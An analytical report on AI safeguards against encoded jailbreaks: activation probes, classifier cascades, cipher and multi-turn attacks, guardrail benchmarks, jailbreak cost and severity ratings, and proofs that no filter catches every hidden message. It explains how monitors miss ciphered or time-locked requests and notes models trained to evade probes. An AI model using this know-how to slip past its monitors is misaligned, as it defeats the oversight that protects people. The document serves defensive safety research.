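Anthropic's final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and if the score passes a threshold, a text classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives a logit of 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined logit is 1.2. The classifier's score can outweigh a slightly positive probe score, but it must be strongly negative to outweigh a very high one. The earlier cascade didn't combine its two classifiers' scores.

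Anthropic ran the system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the text classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The system needed 3.5% as much computation as the older pair of input and output classifiers. If the older pair had added 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the new system would add less than 1%.

Outside participants then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

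| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Computation (older system = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is more certain than the improvement in security, which depends on a single discovery. If the new system and the cascade were equally easy to break, and the six vulnerabilities found in them were spread randomly across the queries, the new system would have had one or none about half the time. The new system also refused slightly more live traffic than the cascade. The safest conclusion is that Anthropic cut the computation its checks need to about an eighth of the cascade's without making them noticeably weaker.

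Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the attempts used a cipher, so their result says little about encoded text in particular.

### Probes on ciphered text

He and colleagues tested a probe they had trained on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, by giving the model conversations in which a cipher disguised the user's messages. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to read each cipher, using ordinary chatbot conversations, and tested the probe again without retraining it.

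| Cipher | What it does | AUROC before the model learned it | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ASCII numbers | Writes each character as its number | 61.3% | 98.0% |
| Fibonacci order | Rearranges the letters in each word | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Polybius square | Writes each letter as a row and column in a scrambled grid | 61.5% | 97.1% |
| Adjacent swap | Swaps neighbouring letters, so "brew" becomes "rbwe" | 64.2% | 98.9% |
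| Random substitution | Replaces letters using a scrambled alphabet | 61.5% | 98.7% |

The probe's AUROC was 99.9% on plain text. When the model couldn't read a cipher, the probe did only a little better than guessing, which would score 50%. That small advantage may have come from clues that a cipher leaves in place, such as message length. Once the model could read the cipher, its activations for disguised and plain messages were apparently similar enough that the probe's old weights still worked.

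This is good evidence that the probe responds to a message's meaning and not only to the use of a cipher. Each copy of the model had learned its cipher from ordinary conversations, and the probe had not been trained on any of the five ciphers.

The probe was still less accurate on ciphered text than on plain text. It ranked a harmful exchange below a harmless one in 0.1% of plain-text pairs, compared with 1.1% to 2.9% of pairs for the ciphers. The abstract gives the ciphers' AUROC (the share of pairs ranked correctly) as "over 98.85%", but only one of the five ciphers reached that level. Because He and colleagues report only ordinary AUROC for the ciphers, their results don't show how many ciphered attacks the probe would catch at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

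### Monitoring models that customers have fine-tuned

Probes may also help with codes that customers teach to a private copy of a model through fine-tuning. Youstra and colleagues tested this in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*.

They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B, some for ordinary purposes such as answering questions about proteins and others to answer harmful requests in a cipher. Their probe was simpler than Anthropic's and used the activations of one middle layer at the last token of the text. They trained a single probe on activations from many copies, then tested it on new prompts and on three ciphers that weren't in its training data.

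The first cipher was a scrambled alphabet with a new key. The second was a Polybius square, which belongs to a family of ciphers absent from the training. The third, EndSpeak, hides a message in a poem by ending each line with one of its words. The training included a similar cipher that hides the words at the start of the lines. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each monitor caught.

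| Monitor | New scrambled alphabet | EndSpeak | Polybius square |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet, reading the text | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| The fine-tuned copy, asked to judge the text | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The probe's main advantage was on the poems, which aren't obviously encoded. Claude Sonnet and the fine-tuned copy did slightly better on the other two ciphers, but this isn't very impressive, because they had been instructed to flag encoded messages, among other things, and scrambled letters are obviously encoded. Asking the fine-tuned copy to judge itself is also risky, since the customer controls its training and could teach it to give the wrong verdict. The probe was at least 99.6% accurate on every set of harmless prompts, while Claude's accuracy fell to 83% on one set of general questions.

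However, the test has a serious weakness, because every ciphered prompt was harmful and went to a copy of the model that the researchers had trained for harm. A probe could have scored well just by recognizing ciphered text, or even by recognizing which copies had had the harmful training. Such a probe would be useless to a company whose customers have innocent reasons to use a code. The same doubt applies to DecipherGuard's retrained classifier, because its test also had no harmless encoded prompts.

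One of the paper's results adds to this doubt. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers, and adding just one family of ciphers to its training greatly improved its performance. Youstra and colleagues interpret this as the probe learning a more general idea of harm, but one family would also be enough to teach it that ciphered text is always harmful.

He and colleagues got good results with a probe that had no such training, which seems to contradict this finding. Their probe used every layer and many parts of the text, while the simpler one used a single layer and the last token, so it may have missed information present elsewhere. The models and fine-tuning also differed. Training the simpler probe on both harmful and harmless ciphered prompts would help settle the question.

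### Whether a probe can read whatever its model can

A probe may miss a disguised request that its model understands. If the disguise defeats the model too, the attacker gets a useless answer, but if it defeats only the probe, the attacker may get a useful one.

A probe can still miss a harmful request that the model can find. DeepMind's simple linear probe missed 99.1% of the attacks in very long prompts, while Flash missed only 6.1% when asked directly. The probe averaged its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request could barely change the result. The very long prompts in DeepMind's harmless set averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If 100 tokens in a prompt of that length had a logit of 5 and all the others had −1, the average would be about −0.999, compared with −1 without the request.

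The chosen probe missed only 3% of the same attacks, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect them. The probe computes a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and uses the highest. Anthropic's short averages should avoid the same dilution, but its comparison of probes and text classifiers used at most 20,000 tokens per exchange, so it didn't test prompts nearly this long.

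Attacks hidden in stories are harder to detect, and the chosen probe missed about twice as many of them as Flash did, even though it used Flash's own activations. Flash can do further computation to judge whether a story hides an attack, but a probe relies on what the model computed while reading the prompt for another purpose. That may not include a clear judgment about harm.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, notes that probes show what someone can decode from a model's activations, but not whether the model uses that information. This limitation matters less for a guardrail than for a scientist, since a reliable warning sign is useful whatever the model does with the information. The survey also describes a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues detected hidden bad behavior in specially trained models, using a probe whose training examples contained neither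 the behavior nor its trigger.

There is some evidence that probes can handle forms of text they weren't trained on. He and colleagues trained one probe only on English exchanges and tested it on other languages. Its AUROC was 99.66%, compared with 99.74% for a probe also trained on those languages. Their results on five ciphers support the same conclusion, but those ciphers all work on individual characters. A code that replaces whole words, such as one that uses "soil" to mean flour, may be different, because the model has to distinguish the agreed meaning from the ordinary one. EndSpeak is the closest to such a code in these studies, but the probe that detected it had been trained on a very similar code.

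The evidence on partial understanding is weaker still. He and colleagues tested ciphers that the model couldn't read and ciphers it had learned, but none that it only partly understood. The probe's performance might fall gradually as the model misreads more words, or it might collapse while the model can still give a useful answer. Testing the same probe at several stages of the cipher training would show which.

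A probe might work even on a model that can barely use a cipher. Youstra and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B reasoned poorly in a scrambled alphabet, even after fine-tuning, while larger models did better. Yet a probe built by He and colleagues reached 98.7% on a model of the same size with the same kind of cipher. Recognizing that a message is about a dangerous disease is easier than answering a difficult question about it, which may explain the result. The comparison is loose, though, because the two teams fine-tuned their models differently.

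Timing may also matter, because a model may not work out a difficult cipher until it writes the decoded text in its reasoning. DeepMind's probes cover only the prompt, so they could miss a message that the model decodes later. Anthropic's probe keeps scoring while the model writes, so it could still detect the message after the model decodes it.

All of this assumes that nobody has trained the model to evade the probe. A customer who can fine-tune a model might try to do so. In 2025 work by McGuinness and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, language models learned to evade probes they hadn't encountered in training. Neither cipher study tested an attacker who adapted to the probe.

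## How guardrails are tested and what the tests found

The share of flagged exchanges that are real attacks depends mostly on how rare attacks are, so a detector's detection rate doesn't show it. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which ten are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges. On average it will catch 9.5 attacks and raise about 500 false alarms.

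share of flags that are real = (a × c) / (a × c + (1 − a) × f)

Here a is the share of exchanges that are attacks, c is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate. With these assumed numbers, 1.9% of flags are real, or about one in 54. The same detector looks very different when attacks are more common:

| Attacks per million exchanges | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
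|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 250 | 99.9% |

Researchers often build test sets that are half harmful, as in the last row. A detector can therefore seem almost infallible in a paper and still be wrong about nearly everything it flags in use. In the first row, a perfect detection rate would catch an average of only 0.5 more attacks, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 250 false alarms.

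Even though only one flag in 54 is a real attack, the detector is useful, because without it a person would have to read 100,000 exchanges to find one attack. But if a company banned users after a single flag, 98% of its bans would punish innocent people. Waiting for several flags on one account helps less than it seems to, because the same people tend to set off false alarms repeatedly. For example, a programmer who pastes in Base64 every day may set off the detector every day.

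The false-positive rate also depends on what the testers count as harmless. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, into four groups, from prohibited to benign. One of the middle groups covers low-risk work that helps defenders more than attackers, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic blocks a large fraction of these requests on purpose, to leave a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A security engineer would probably count those blocks as false positives, but Anthropic might not do so in its own tests.

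### Fixed prompts, adaptive attacks and paid attackers

The easiest way to test a guardrail is to send it a fixed set of prompts, called a benchmark. Anyone can repeat the test, and every guardrail gets the same prompts, so benchmarks allow broad comparisons. The industry consortium MLCommons tested 39 models, and all of them scored worse under jailbreak attack than in their ordinary safety tests.

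A fixed set of prompts, however, can't adapt to the guardrail. Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter caught nearly every attack until they let the attack program account for the filter. Developers can also train a guardrail on the kinds of prompt used to test it, as DecipherGuard's developers did with all ten of their attack types. A good result on fixed prompts therefore shows only that the guardrail stops known attacks in roughly their known form. A bad result is more informative because it shows that attackers can get past the guardrail with existing methods.

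In adaptive testing, the attacker sees the outcome of each attempt and changes the attack in response. Repeated attempts improve the odds even for an attacker who learns nothing from failures. If a detector catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has a 51% chance of getting at least one past it. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

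For prompt injection, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched by the AI safety start-up Gray Swan in December 2026, records whether an attacker compromises the model within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica, the rates ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, a success rate of about 17% per attempt would produce the higher figure. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The reported results don't cover encodings, and prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, so the tracker's method is more useful here than its ranking.

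Adaptive testing takes more work, because the tester has to run a new search against each system. It also makes guardrails harder to compare, because each one faces different prompts and a search may fail either because the guardrail is strong or because the search program is poor.

Paid human testers can invent methods that no program would try, and they can tell an odd but useful answer from a refusal. Their results depend on how skilled they are, how long they work and what the company pays for. In Anthropic's bounty programs, participants found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against its newest system. That result is informative about the system under the programs' rules, but it shows little about how the system compares with Google's or OpenAI's, because nobody set the same people the same task there. Companies can also keep the search open indefinitely. Anthropic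 now invites researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws.

### Thirteen guardrails around one small model

Wang and colleagues compared 13 versions of nine guardrails. They used each one to protect Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, against nine kinds of attack. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the model's answer the highest score on a five-point harmfulness scale. They also measured delay, memory use and false alarms, because a guardrail that stops attacks may still be too slow or too strict to use.

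Most of the attack prompts were the same whichever guardrail was being tested. Some came from public collections, and the researchers had tuned others to the protected model. Only three attacks (TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming) adapted to the guarded system during the test. In X-Teaming, several AI agents plan an attack carried out over a conversation and revise it after each reply.

The table shows six of the configurations. One is the unguarded model, and the other five check only the prompt. The third and fourth columns break down the figures in the second.

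| Guardrail | Success rate, nine attacks | X-Teaming | Other eight attacks (calculated) | Bengali prompts let through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 23.7% | 91% | 15.2% | |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 96% | 14.9% | 100% |
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 91% | 14.2% | 95.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 91% | 7.0% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 96% | 4.1% | 79.7% |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 92% | 3.7% | 34.9% |

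GuardReasoner, which reasons about a prompt before judging it, had the lowest average attack success rate across the nine attacks. The average doesn't show that it cut the success rate of eight attacks by about three-quarters but had no effect on the ninth, X-Teaming.

Adaptive attacks don't always succeed. LLM-Fuzzer also adapts, and GuardReasoner reduced its success rate from 49% to 1%. X-Teaming both adapts and spreads the request over a conversation, and these guardrails seem to have failed because of that combination. Three versions that read the conversation as well as the answer did no better, and X-Teaming succeeded against them 95% or 96% of the time.

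None of the attacks used Base64 or a cipher. The closest was a set of 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, which isn't an encoding but can get past a detector in a similar way. Llama Guard let through 95.2% of them and Prompt Guard all of them. The attack success rate was still only 4.4% with either guardrail, the same as with none. The protected model refused the other prompts or failed to give a seriously harmful answer, possibly because a model of this size writes poor Bengali. The test doesn't show what would happen with a stronger model, which might answer far more of the same prompts.

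DrAttack, which splits a request into harmless-looking pieces, gave a similar result. Llama Guard missed 84% of those prompts, but only 10% of the attacks succeeded.

The share of attempts that a guardrail lets through appears to measure different things depending on whether the guardrail checks prompts or answers. For guardrails that check prompts, the researchers counted every attack prompt that got through, including those the model then refused. For guardrails that check answers, they apparently counted only the harmful answers that the guardrail missed, since the share equals the attack success rate in all nine tests. GuardReasoner's share is 28.0% when it checks prompts and 14.1% when it checks answers, even though its attack success rates are almost the same, at 13.5% and 14.1%.

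Checking answers as well as prompts reduced false alarms. On prompts that look harmful but aren't, WildGuard flagged more than 10% when it read only the prompt and less than 5% when it also read the answer. One version of SelfDefend did worst on these prompts, flagging 22.1%. GradientCuff, another guardrail, flagged 8.3% of ordinary instructions, about 80 times the rate Anthropic aimed for.

Most guardrails added no more than half a second to a reply, but GuardReasoner was among the slowest and used the most memory. Wang and colleagues ranked the guardrails by the average of five measures (attack success, attempts let through, delay, memory and false alarms), each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Prompt Guard ranked first, and GuardReasoner's prompt check ranked last even though it stopped the most attacks.

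It came below SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to a prompt and compares the replies. More attacks succeeded with SmoothLLM than with no guardrail at all (30.3% against 23.7%). The whole increase came from one set of multi-turn prompts, on which the success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that random changes mainly disrupt gibberish suffixes. That explains why SmoothLLM gave little protection, but not why more attacks succeeded with it.

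The ranking gives memory use the same weight as attack success, which might suit someone running a model on a single graphics card. A company worried about chemical weapons should read the separate columns instead of the ranking.

### Filters around a whole system

Most jailbreak research tests a model without any filters. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten published attacks with a filter also checking the prompt and the answer. They used 417 harmful requests, seven protected models and six filters. For each harmful request, they also wrote a harmless one on the same subject, such as a question about a weapon's history in place of one about how to make it.

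The final version, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, concludes that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak. Xin and colleagues infer that earlier work may have overestimated how dangerous these attacks are in practice. That inference is reasonable because some attacks that fooled a model more than 90% of the time produced prompts that several filters caught easily.

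But "at least one filter" is a weak condition, because one of the six, Prompt Guard, flagged every harmless prompt in this study, and a filter that flags everything will catch any jailbreak. Without it, the best detector was OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which let through less than 5% of jailbreaks in most tests but also flagged 14% of the harmless counterparts. A company also can't choose the right filter after seeing the attack. If it ran the five filters other than Prompt Guard together, they would wrongly flag between 14% and 43% of those harmless prompts, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped.

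In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Prompt Guard let through 94% of the prompts from TAP, while here it flagged between 94% and 100% of them, depending on the protected model. Prompt Guard sorts text into three classes: harmless, injection and jailbreak. Perhaps only one team blocked prompts labeled as injection. Whatever the cause, a detector's name isn't enough to identify what someone tested, because the threshold and the treatment of its labels matter just as much.

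One of the ten attacks, CodeChameleon, encrypts the request and presents it as a programming task, so its results isolate the effect of a cipher better than any in the comparison of 13 guardrails. Without filters, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 71% of these requests. The table shows what each filter caught. Its last column comes from the separate test on harmless prompts in plain English.

| Filter | Encrypted prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Neither flagged | Harmless plain prompts flagged |
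|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 10% | 59% | 41% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 85% | 13% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 100% | 51% | 0% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| GradSafe | 0% | not tested | 100% | 12% |
| o3 | 97% | 95% | 2% | 14% |

OpenAI's filter and Llama Guard did much better on the answers than on the prompts. The attack encrypts the request, but the answers were presumably readable enough for an ordinary filter to recognize. This supports checking outputs as a defense against encoded requests, though the check would be less effective if the attacker also got the answer disguised.

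The 41% of exchanges that OpenAI's filter missed include some in which GPT-4o refused. Since 71% of the requests got a harmful answer before filtering, between 12% and 41% of requests both got a harmful answer and passed the filter. That share is at most 13% for Llama Guard and at most 2% for o3.

InjecGuard, a detector built to catch prompt injections, probably got its perfect score on encrypted requests by reacting to the form of the prompt, a block of scrambled text in a programming task. It recognized only about 47% of harmful requests in plain English, and it is unlikely to have been better at interpreting the encrypted ones. o3 may also have reacted to the form, although a reasoning model could have decoded the text.

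A test with harmless encrypted prompts would settle this, but all the harmless prompts here were in plain English. The same was true in the tests of DecipherGuard and of the probe for fine-tuned models.

The researchers generated the attacks against the protected models without trying to get past the filters, then checked whether each filter would have caught them. This may help explain why Llama Guard flagged about 95% of prompts from Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, while X-Teaming got past it almost every time in the other study. The attacks also differ in other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

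Running time varied more than accuracy. Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds per exchange, o3 took 7.22 seconds, and GradSafe, which calculates how the model's parameters would change in response to a prompt, took 40.67 seconds. (The paper's text gives some of these figures in milliseconds, but its table gives seconds, the only plausible unit for o3.) At $0.0096 per exchange, checking a million exchanges with o3 would cost $9,600, so o3 makes more sense as the second detector in a cascade than as the first.

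### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

The small open models in both studies are far weaker than the models leading companies sell. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four current flagships with whatever safeguards their developers had added. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 attacks by combining their 67 techniques at random, and an experienced tester specified another 500 by hand.

The researchers tested attacks in stages because running every attack on every request would have cost too much. They first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it succeeded on at least half the requests in a field, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again succeeded on at least half, on the full 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three-quarters of those 72 requests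 in at least one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Each cost is an average, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The averages imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. They exclude the cost of building the toolkit, and an attacker without it would need more time and possibly more money. The difference in cost between the models is more meaningful than the dollar amounts.

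Expertise made a larger difference than one would guess from the prices. More than three-quarters of the attacks the expert specified for Grok were universal in some field, about 12 times the rate for random combinations. For Gemini, the expert's rate was about 26 times the random rate. The expert mostly found the same weak points as random search but exploited them better.

The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, slightly overstates the results by claiming that $58 paid for the development of an attack on Grok that drew out harmful information in every field FAR.AI tested. In the full report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that works reliably in at least one field, and neither method produced a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

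The announcement also gives $24 as the cost in cyber, Grok's weakest field. A more careful estimate in the report's appendix puts cyber at $206, the highest of the four fields where Grok failed. This estimate includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and discounts near-copies of the same idea. The models rank in the same order under both methods, but the fields don't.

The $14,000 figure comes from a standard argument about events that haven't happened. If 0.3% of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random draws would miss every one of them about 5% of the time:

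(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the possible combinations of its techniques work. There are more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could still work, though there may be none. The expert's 500 attempts also found nothing, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the same companies' previous models, held up too.

The larger gap is that all the attacks were fixed in advance, so "none found" applies only to common, ready-made attacks. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that search against the live system because of their cost, and acknowledge that these work best against the strongest safeguards. One of the excluded methods, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got almost everything past Anthropic's detector in tests by Zhu and colleagues. In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentioned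 a recent jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with a cyberattack.

Readers can learn little about encodings from these results, because each attack could include one encoding, another change of form, or neither, and the report doesn't give separate success rates for each. Its charts show how much some techniques raised the success rate, but the techniques are numbered rather than named to avoid helping attackers. The random attacks would be a good way to measure the effect of Base64, because the toolkit chose each technique independently of the others. FAR.AI could publish an average for all its encodings without revealing much to attackers.

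This test might also make an encoding look more effective than it is. Three automated graders checked whether an answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the expected harmful details. They agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the counts of jailbreaks are probably too low. But neither the graders nor the reviewers checked whether the details were correct, so a confident answer could count as a jailbreak even if the cipher had caused the model to get the details wrong.

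Timm and colleagues don't expect this omission to matter because they read Zhu and colleagues as showing that capability loss disappears in stronger models, which overstates the result. The average loss was small for the best Claude model, but the elaborate ciphers that most often got past the detector still reduced accuracy by about a third. The omission can't explain why FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for two models and none for the others, though it could affect how serious some of those jailbreaks are.

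### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

In June 2026, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 a few days after its launch. According to AI Frontiers, the reason was an alleged jailbreak that worked only for a narrow part of cybersecurity. The jailbreak reportedly used a rephrased request rather than an encoding. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the shutdown as a brief suspension under export controls and reports that Anthropic announced the model's return on June 30.

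The episode showed that companies and officials had no agreed way to tell whether a jailbreak was a minor fault or an emergency. For software flaws, they have the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw by how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it could do.

Anthropic followed with a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each step is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four questions:

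- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of task does it work on?
- How much effort and skill with language models does it take to use?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the rating is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum rating, which Anthropic may raise but not lower. For example, it might raise the rating if no fix is available soon.

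A jailbreak's rating can fall over time as existing tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw at that time would have rated highly. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that it scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components, two for severity and two for likelihood, and that the total gives a rating from low to critical. The gain in capability matters most because it limits how much the other scores can change the rating. The Forum is taking comments until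 December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

The last column of the table applies the components to a cipher that gets past a guardrail but damages the model's answers. The entries in that column are estimates, since the Forum hasn't rated any such case.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | A cipher that damages answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards | Below 3, possibly 0 |
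| Capability scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber task | Often high, since a cipher can carry any request |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by an expert | A novice can run an automated task | Lower if someone has to correct errors |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | High for Morse code, low for an elaborate private cipher |

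Anthropic's draft treats unreliable answers the same way. If a technique produces many answers and only an expert can tell which ones work, the capability gain is smaller, because the attacker still has to supply the expert judgment.

ROT13 and Morse code are both public and can encode any English sentence, so they would score about the same for scope and discovery. But ROT13 barely lowered the scores of Zhu and colleagues' research agents, while Morse code cut them by more than half. If both got past the same guardrail, ROT13 might deserve a 3 for capability gain and Morse code a 1. The agents were doing research, not attacking computers, so the difference in an attack could be larger or smaller.

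The rating would also have to change with the model. A cipher that ruins one model's answers may hardly affect its successor's. That would raise the rating, although better public tools would lower it. A company that rated a cipher "low" in 2026 would need to test it again on each new release.

Capability loss may protect less in cybersecurity than in chemistry. Someone with a faulty program can run it, read the error message and ask the model to try again, while someone following wrong instructions in a laboratory may not find out for weeks, and perhaps only by getting hurt. Where a computer can check the answers easily, an attacker can tolerate a cipher that makes most of them wrong, so a rating based on the average answer would understate the risk.

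## Whether any filter can catch every encoding

A test shows only how a guardrail handled the attacks someone tried. Some computer scientists have looked for a more general answer by proof, and in three of their arguments they conclude that no filter can catch everything. Each argument depends on assumptions about the filter, the model or the user, and some of these assumptions fit real guardrails much better than others.

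### Programs whose behavior nobody can predict

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with the computer programs that models read and write. Suppose an assistant must not write programs that delete a customer's photos. A user asks for a program that goes through the even numbers above 2, looking for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and deletes the photos if it finds one. To judge this program correctly, a filter would have to determine whether such a number exists, a question mathematicians have not settled in nearly three centuries.

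Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a property. Glukhov and colleagues infer that no filter can reliably detect forbidden programs.

They concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, because computers have limited memory and models handle limited amounts of text, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard. The theorem also concerns programs, not ordinary requests such as a question in Base64, which can be decoded predictably. *Position*, the published version of the paper (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), still describes judging any text by its meaning as undecidable, which goes further than the proof.

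A cautious filter could block every program whose behavior it can't establish. It would block many harmless programs, but it is still possible under Rice's theorem, which rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly.

### A code that the filter doesn't know

Glukhov and colleagues have a second result that does apply to texts of limited length. It has three premises:

- A disguise doesn't make a forbidden answer acceptable. If a cake recipe is forbidden, so is any coded version that the user can decode.
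- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- The filter reads only the answer and doesn't know which codes the user knows.

Suppose the filter permits "Brew the tea" and forbids a certain cake recipe. Some code could turn that recipe into "Brew the tea". The model could have applied the code, and the user may know how to reverse it, so by the first premise the filter must forbid "Brew the tea" too. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence the filter permits, so it must permit either everything or nothing.

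The proof is valid, but it relies on some very strange codes. To write a code that turns one particular recipe into "Brew the tea", a user would already need the recipe. Anyone else needs a general method such as a cipher, and ciphers usually produce text that looks scrambled. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would have to use codes that don't depend on knowing the answer. The proof also requires the filter to forbid any sentence that might be a coded recipe, however unlikely that is. A detector with a threshold acts on how likely it is, and for "Brew the tea" it is extremely unlikely.

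The third premise doesn't hold for an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt along with the answer, when the user explains the code in the conversation. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover such checks or checks on the prompt alone, though a user could still split a request across separate conversations.

Cryptography, like fine-tuning, could keep the key from the classifier. Two parties can agree on a secret key even if a third party reads every message they exchange. But a language model's half of the secret is on the computers of the company running the model, where the company can look for it.

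### A box that takes too long to open

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) relies on a difference in computing power instead of a shared secret. Imagine that a visitor brings an office a locked box that takes ten minutes of steady turning to open. The note inside asks for the cake recipe. The guard at the door may spend only one minute on each visitor, but the clerk inside has an hour, so only the clerk can read the note.

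Rivest and colleagues introduced the time-lock puzzle in 1996. A sender can encrypt a message quickly, but decrypting it takes a set amount of computation. Using more computers in parallel doesn't help, because each step depends on the one before. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares the puzzle to a locked box.

The guard could simply turn away everyone who carries a box. The theorem therefore makes a stronger claim, that the box can look exactly like a harmless prompt to any filter without the time to open it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the peer-reviewed version, assume the following:

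- The filter does much less computation than the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers generally believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- Users send a great variety of harmless prompts, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
- The filter has no access to the model's weights or other internal workings.
- The filter has to work for every possible model, including one that someone has built to find and open these boxes.

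The gap in computation that the theorem requires can be enormous. If a puzzle takes t steps to open, the theorem usually covers filters limited to about t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 1/2, a puzzle that takes a trillion steps to open defeats filters limited to about a million steps. A protected model with a hundred times as many parameters as its detector has a computational advantage closer to a hundredfold than a millionfold. A stronger assumption about the puzzle would cover smaller gaps, so the theorem alone doesn't show how small a detector can safely be.

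A message can be hidden in the choice of a harmless prompt only if there are enough harmless prompts to choose from. If users could send only 1,024 different prompts, the choice of prompt could carry at most ten bits, far too few for a lock and a note. A general chatbot accepts so many prompts that this is no real limit.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept for a company guarding its own model. The model in the proof checks its prompts for hidden messages, decodes any it finds and follows them. Ball and colleagues admit that this behavior may be "contrived". An ordinary model must be told how to find and decode the message, and the filter can read those instructions.

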